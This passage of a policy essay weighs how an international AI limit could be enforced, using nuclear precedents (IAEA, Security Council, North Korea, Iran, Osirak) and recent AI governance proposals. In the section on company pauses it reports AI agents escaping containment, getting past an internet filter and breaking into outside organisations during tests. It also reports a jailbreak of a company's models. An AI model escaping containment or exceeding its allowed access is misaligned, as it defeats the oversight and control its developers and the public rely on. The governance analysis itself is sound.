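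Finke looked at how a treaty limiting AI might end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in the survey includes conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. Companies would lobby for conditions that are easy to meet, and if they expected the limits to expire, they could use the time to prepare. Under a research ban, they might collect promising ideas and test them all as soon as it became legal. Governments could limit the damage by relaxing the ban gradually, starting with experiments small enough for inspectors to review one at a time.

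## Who could enforce a limit

After IAEA inspectors report a violation, the Agency's Statute and the UN Charter set out what happens next:

1. If the Agency's Board of Governors finds a breach, it calls on the government to put things right and reports the case to the UN Security Council.
2. The Council decides whether the case threatens international peace. In the meantime it can demand that the government stop particular activities.
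3. The Council can impose sanctions, such as cutting off trade, transport or diplomatic relations.
4. As a last resort, it can authorise force.

A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Every UN member must then carry it out, even if it conflicts with another treaty. The Council can therefore forbid research that the NPT protects. In July 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend all work on enrichment, "including research and development".

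The process is slow. An exile group exposed Iran's hidden plants in August 2002, the Board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The NPT also has no mechanism for deciding whether a party has violated it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Board can rule only on compliance with safeguards agreements, and work on bomb design does not necessarily breach them.

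### Getting round the veto

In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again, because it had not explained the uranium particles at two undeclared sites. The Board did not vote to refer the case to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when the referral passed by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, since China and Russia, which voted against it, can veto any new sanctions.

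The 2015 Iran deal included a way round the veto, known as snapback. A government in the deal could complain to the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council would then vote on whether to *continue* Iran's relief from sanctions, and if that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned. A permanent member could therefore bring sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and no other member could veto their return. Baruch had similarly proposed penalties that no permanent member could block in 1946.

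France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The United States had tried in 2020, but most Council members thought it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Russia and China call the European move invalid, and although they could not block the sanctions, they have kept the UN from monitoring them. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that was supposed to report on violations, although eleven members voted for it. The panel had never started work. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), the two countries had also rejected eight candidates for it, and the sanctions committee had no chair and could not act.

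Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. But a government that considers them void is unlikely to enforce them, and no UN panel will report on whether it does. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) suggests that France and others could set up their own monitoring team, as a group of countries did after a Russian veto ended the UN's North Korea panel in 2024. An AI treaty could copy snapback and make penalties automatic, but governments would still have to apply them.

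### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors catching a country they could not stop. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had only about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its nuclear complex in Yongbyon. One plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples had several ages, so North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more than once and probably had more than it admitted.

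The Agency demanded to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, partly because China opposed them. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. The following year the American government considered bombing Yongbyon but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

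Instead the two governments made a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and probably prevented North Korea from making a lot of plutonium. But it covered only known facilities, and North Korea was meanwhile getting centrifuge technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had taken Dutch designs to Pakistan.

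The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Board reported the case again, and the Council discussed it in April but took no action. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea has since carried out five more tests and, by recent outside estimates, has about 50 warheads.

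The inspectors had done their job, since governments knew about North Korea's hidden plutonium 13 years before its first nuclear test. But other countries were not willing to impose any penalty that North Korea feared. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and nobody wanted to fight a war near Seoul, a city of ten million people. Any state that can cause that much harm could probably break a research ban without being stopped, including the United States and China, the two states that matter most in AI.

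### The attack on Osirak

Governments that lose faith in the Security Council sometimes use force on their own. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start up. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

In a 2011 study based on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged the long-standing claim that the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor proved a single air raid can stop a nuclear programme. She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, without a firm decision or a dedicated weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it.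 After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium, with far more staff and money. This route was slower and more difficult, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

Other historians put less weight on the raid. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that Saddam was already talking in the late 1970s about what a bomb would let him do to Israel. If he had wanted one all along, the raid changed his method and urgency more than his aim. Either way, Iraq moved from a large reactor that foreigners could watch to hidden workshops.

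A later Israeli raid, on Syria, had a better result. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor, and Syria is not known to have tried again. Syria had depended on North Korean help, had fewer nuclear scientists than Iraq, and was in a civil war within four years.

### Iran after the bombing

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined about a week later. The strikes badly damaged all three of Iran's working enrichment plants. The Pentagon said in July that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years, while a leaked early American intelligence assessment had suggested a delay of months.

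Israel also tried to destroy knowledge by killing the people who had it. Its ambassador in Paris said it had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists and engineers, and that this would make it much harder for Iran to build a weapon. Assassins widely believed to work for Israel had killed at least five others between 2010 and 2020. David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over decades. Both claims may be right. Experienced designers are hard to replace quickly, but Iran has trained thousands of nuclear engineers and kept written records.

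The uranium is a more immediate worry. Before the attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or more than ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. Enriching it to weapons grade would leave some of the uranium-235 behind, so the stock is enough for roughly ten bombs. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it, but nobody independent has checked this.

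The bombing left the IAEA knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it. In September the two sides agreed on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November after the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against Iran. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and stopped nearly all remaining inspections.

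An enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how much oversight the IAEA has lost in Iran. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it planned to open the plant and that inspectors could examine its design on site. They were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. A year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it contained uranium, or whether anyone had enriched uranium there.

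By November 2026 inspectors had returned to one site, the Bushehr power station, in September. In its report of 13 November, the Agency concluded that it could not rule out diversion of Iran's declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has said that inspectors may not enter the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and Iran's conditions have been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

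### Whether force works

Supporters of the strikes can point to results. American and Iranian officials both said in spring 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. Years of resolutions had achieved nothing comparable. Even a delay of a few years can be enough if it outlasts the government that wanted the bomb, as it did in Iraq and Syria.

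Critics reply that the attacks may have given Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb. Before the war, American officials consistently said that Iran had not decided to build one. The IAEA used to measure Iran's enriched uranium regularly but can now only estimate where it is. A small secret plant could finish enriching it, and inspectors would be much less likely to notice. Attackers also have to keep striking, and the United States and Israel attacked again within nine months.

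Force has clearly been better at destroying large facilities than at ending the research behind them, as the materials thesis predicts. Whether force is worth using depends mostly on what the attacked government decides afterwards. Iraq's decision seems to have gone against Israel for ten years. It is too early to say what Iran will decide, and outsiders might learn of it late because inspections have been lost.

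Brundage draws a lesson for AI from Iran, where inspectors could establish facts but not settle what to do about them. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, but Iran was still bombed. The United States and Israel also disagreed about whether Iran had decided to make a weapon, which inspectors could not measure. He thinks AI could be a harder case because a dangerous change might take hours or minutes, while the 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from the material for a bomb. If he is right about the speed, a procedure like the Security Council's would be too slow to stop a project already near its goal.

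### Companies that stop themselves

For now, the people running an AI project are best able to stop it. Several companies stopped projects in 2026 after their own systems caused trouble. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a July evaluation and reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

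OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past an internet filter during training, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models until it was confident of its safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

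These pauses show that a company can stop large training runs within days, which weakens the argument that stopping is impractical. But each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and outsiders had little way to check. The pauses applied only to particular models and kinds of training, so researchers could presumably keep working on algorithms. A company that fears losing its lead will find a long pause much harder than a short one, especially if its competitors carry on.

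Joint promises have been weak so far. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on safety measures, including internal controls and outside auditors. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the administration's anger.

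### What a government did to Anthropic

A government can go further with companies on its own territory. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to get round the models' safety restrictions, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary.

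Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

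The order restricted access but did not forbid research. Anthropic could still train new models and study better methods, and its older models stayed online. The ban on access by foreign employees came closest to restricting research, because a company would struggle to improve a model that many of its specialists could not use. The order could apply to staff in California because American export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

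The legal basis was uncertain. The government cited its power to control emerging technologies and exports that foreign military intelligence might use. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. When a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software stays in the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

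In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) thinks the episode shows why the United States needs a permanent agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers defined by Congress. The Pentagon had already been fighting with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so observers could reasonably suspect retaliation. Rasser argues that even a sound technical case deserves a proper process, so his argument does not rely on that suspicion. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) add that informal negotiation ended these limits, as well as reported White House pressure on OpenAI to restrict a new model. A limit that officials impose by letter and lift after a few conversations is a poor basis for a promise to China.

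The European Union has a clearer legal power, because the AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous general-purpose model and fine it for refusing. But the Act applies to models on the European market and explicitly exempts research, testing and development before release. A company could therefore train a model that the Commission would never allow it to sell. The Chinese government has extensive control over companies on its territory and could presumably order one to stop a project, though other countries might not be able to verify that the project had stopped.

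### Slowing down alone

National governments' power over companies would be enough to enforce a limit if one country could slow down without losing to another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States has more room to slow down than most people think. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. Chinese companies learn from published ideas, train on the answers of American models, and copy methods that American companies have already paid to test.

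If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between American and Chinese companies might hardly change. But the delay would slow releases rather than research, since American companies could keep improving their models in private.

Limiting chips or research would slow the work itself but shrink the American lead more. If a company quadruples its training compute every year and a new rule halves what it may use, the company falls six months behind its earlier schedule, because its compute doubles every six months. That is almost the whole current lead, although Chinese companies would also slow down because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the lead but not necessarily eliminate it.

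This is a reasonable argument for a moderate national slowdown. It gets weaker the longer the limits last, because a country that has caught up no longer depends on imitating the leader. It also relies on an estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from imitation, which nobody can measure directly. The United States would need an agreement with China for a ban meant to last decades.

### New bodies with few powers

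Governments and experts proposed several international arrangements in the second half of 2026. Most would regulate how companies test and release AI, and none comes close to the draft treaty's ban on research.

| Proposal or body | Who is behind it | What it would restrict | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | China and 28 other countries | Nothing specific so far | Nobody |
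| Statement on a new institution, September | 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission | Release, through compulsory tests | National governments |
| US–China dialogue and channel for AI incidents, September | The American and Chinese governments | Nothing so far | Nobody |
| Scientists' letter, October | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | How companies contain models that can carry out cyberattacks | A future oversight regime |
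| AI standards body, December | Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford | Dangerous models, and AI that develops AI without strict supervision | Member states, by refusing to trade |

The signatories of the September statement ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI passes agreed levels of capability. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that they reject a slowdown in research and development. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, one of the organisers, expects the two leading countries, the United States and China, to see that safeguards are in their interest. Without those two countries, the institution could still hold meetings but would have no authority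 over most of the companies under discussion.

The scientists, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want developers to keep powerful new models disconnected from outside networks at first. This would make some research slower and less convenient but would not stop a company from training a more capable model. In this way, it resembles the safety rules biologists agreed on at Asilomar.

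Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026) describes China's new organisation as an attempt to govern AI with a focus on developing countries. The American and Chinese governments announced their own dialogue in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The incident channel could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis and give the two governments practice at sharing embarrassing information, which any inspection scheme would need.

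The UN moves even more slowly. Its General Assembly plans to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for a global dialogue in May 2027. UN members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2013, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback in negotiating a binding treaty on them.

### Trager's blacklist

Trager offers the most developed plan for enforcing rules without inspectors. His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. It assesses whether each country has adequate laws and regulators, without sending anyone to inspect banks, and puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid those countries, because mishandling a risky customer can bring huge fines and cut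 them off from dollar payments. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

An AI body could work in much the same way:

1. Member governments agree on safety standards, for example that outside experts must evaluate powerful models.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law, which anyone can read.
3. The body certifies countries that meet the standards and lists those that do not. It checks compliance with data from cloud companies and leading developers.
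4. Members refuse to sell AI chips, cloud services or chip-making equipment to listed countries, or to buy AI products that depend on them.

The standards could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks. They could also require governments to ensure that when AI develops its own successors with little human involvement, the work is strictly supervised and people can stop it. This second rule would restrict a kind of research without banning it.

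Trager thinks such a body could be running within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did. The threat is credible for most countries, because few can make advanced chips without machines from the Netherlands, optics from Germany or materials from Japan. It is much less credible against the United States, which designs most of the chips and owns most of the cloud companies. China would be hurt, but it already faces export controls, so it would lose less by ignoring the body than a country with free access to chips would.

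The financial task force has the same weakness with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but in the following years its members did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. It is also far better at checking laws and regulators than at finding hidden money. A similar body for AI could confirm that a country had a good law on supervising automated research and still miss a secret government laboratory that ignored it.

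This body would most help countries that are willing to regulate but worry about losing business to laxer ones. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* takes a similar view of countries such as Australia, which cannot enforce a pause but can draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other.

### Threatening to sabotage each other

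If no institution can restrain the strongest states, those states might restrain each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

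Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, and that a state expecting sabotage would not try. The attacks could start with spying and escalate to secretly corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on power supplies and, at worst, missile strikes on data centres. The proposal needs no treaty, inspectorate or Security Council vote. They think the threat of sabotage already exists, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

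Critics, including researchers at the RAND Corporation, point out that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power has to retaliate only after an obvious attack. Here a government would have to attack first, in peacetime, based on a guess about what its rival's computers might soon be able to do. A wrong guess could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, but if the government waits for better evidence, the rival may already have finished and copied its model.

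Nobody has defined how much AI progress would justify a war. AI improves in many small steps, so a government could move towards superintelligence without taking any single step that seemed worth fighting over. Supporters of deterrence reply that nuclear deterrence also began with vague threats, and that rivals can clarify them over time. Clarifying the nuclear threats took years and several dangerous crises, and AI may advance too quickly for rivals to repeat that process.

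Another problem with covert sabotage as a deterrent is that the target has to know about it to fear it. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer virus called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed while the control room's screens showed nothing wrong. It worked because the Iranians did not know why their machines were breaking. Once they found out, they improved their defences and replaced the centrifuges, and within a few years they had many more.

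Sabotage is at least plausible against a huge training run at a known site. It would be much harder to use against a small group looking for better algorithms, since an attacker might not know the group existed. Governments that took the threat of sabotage seriously would also have good reason to spread their chips across smaller sites, bury them or keep inspectors out.
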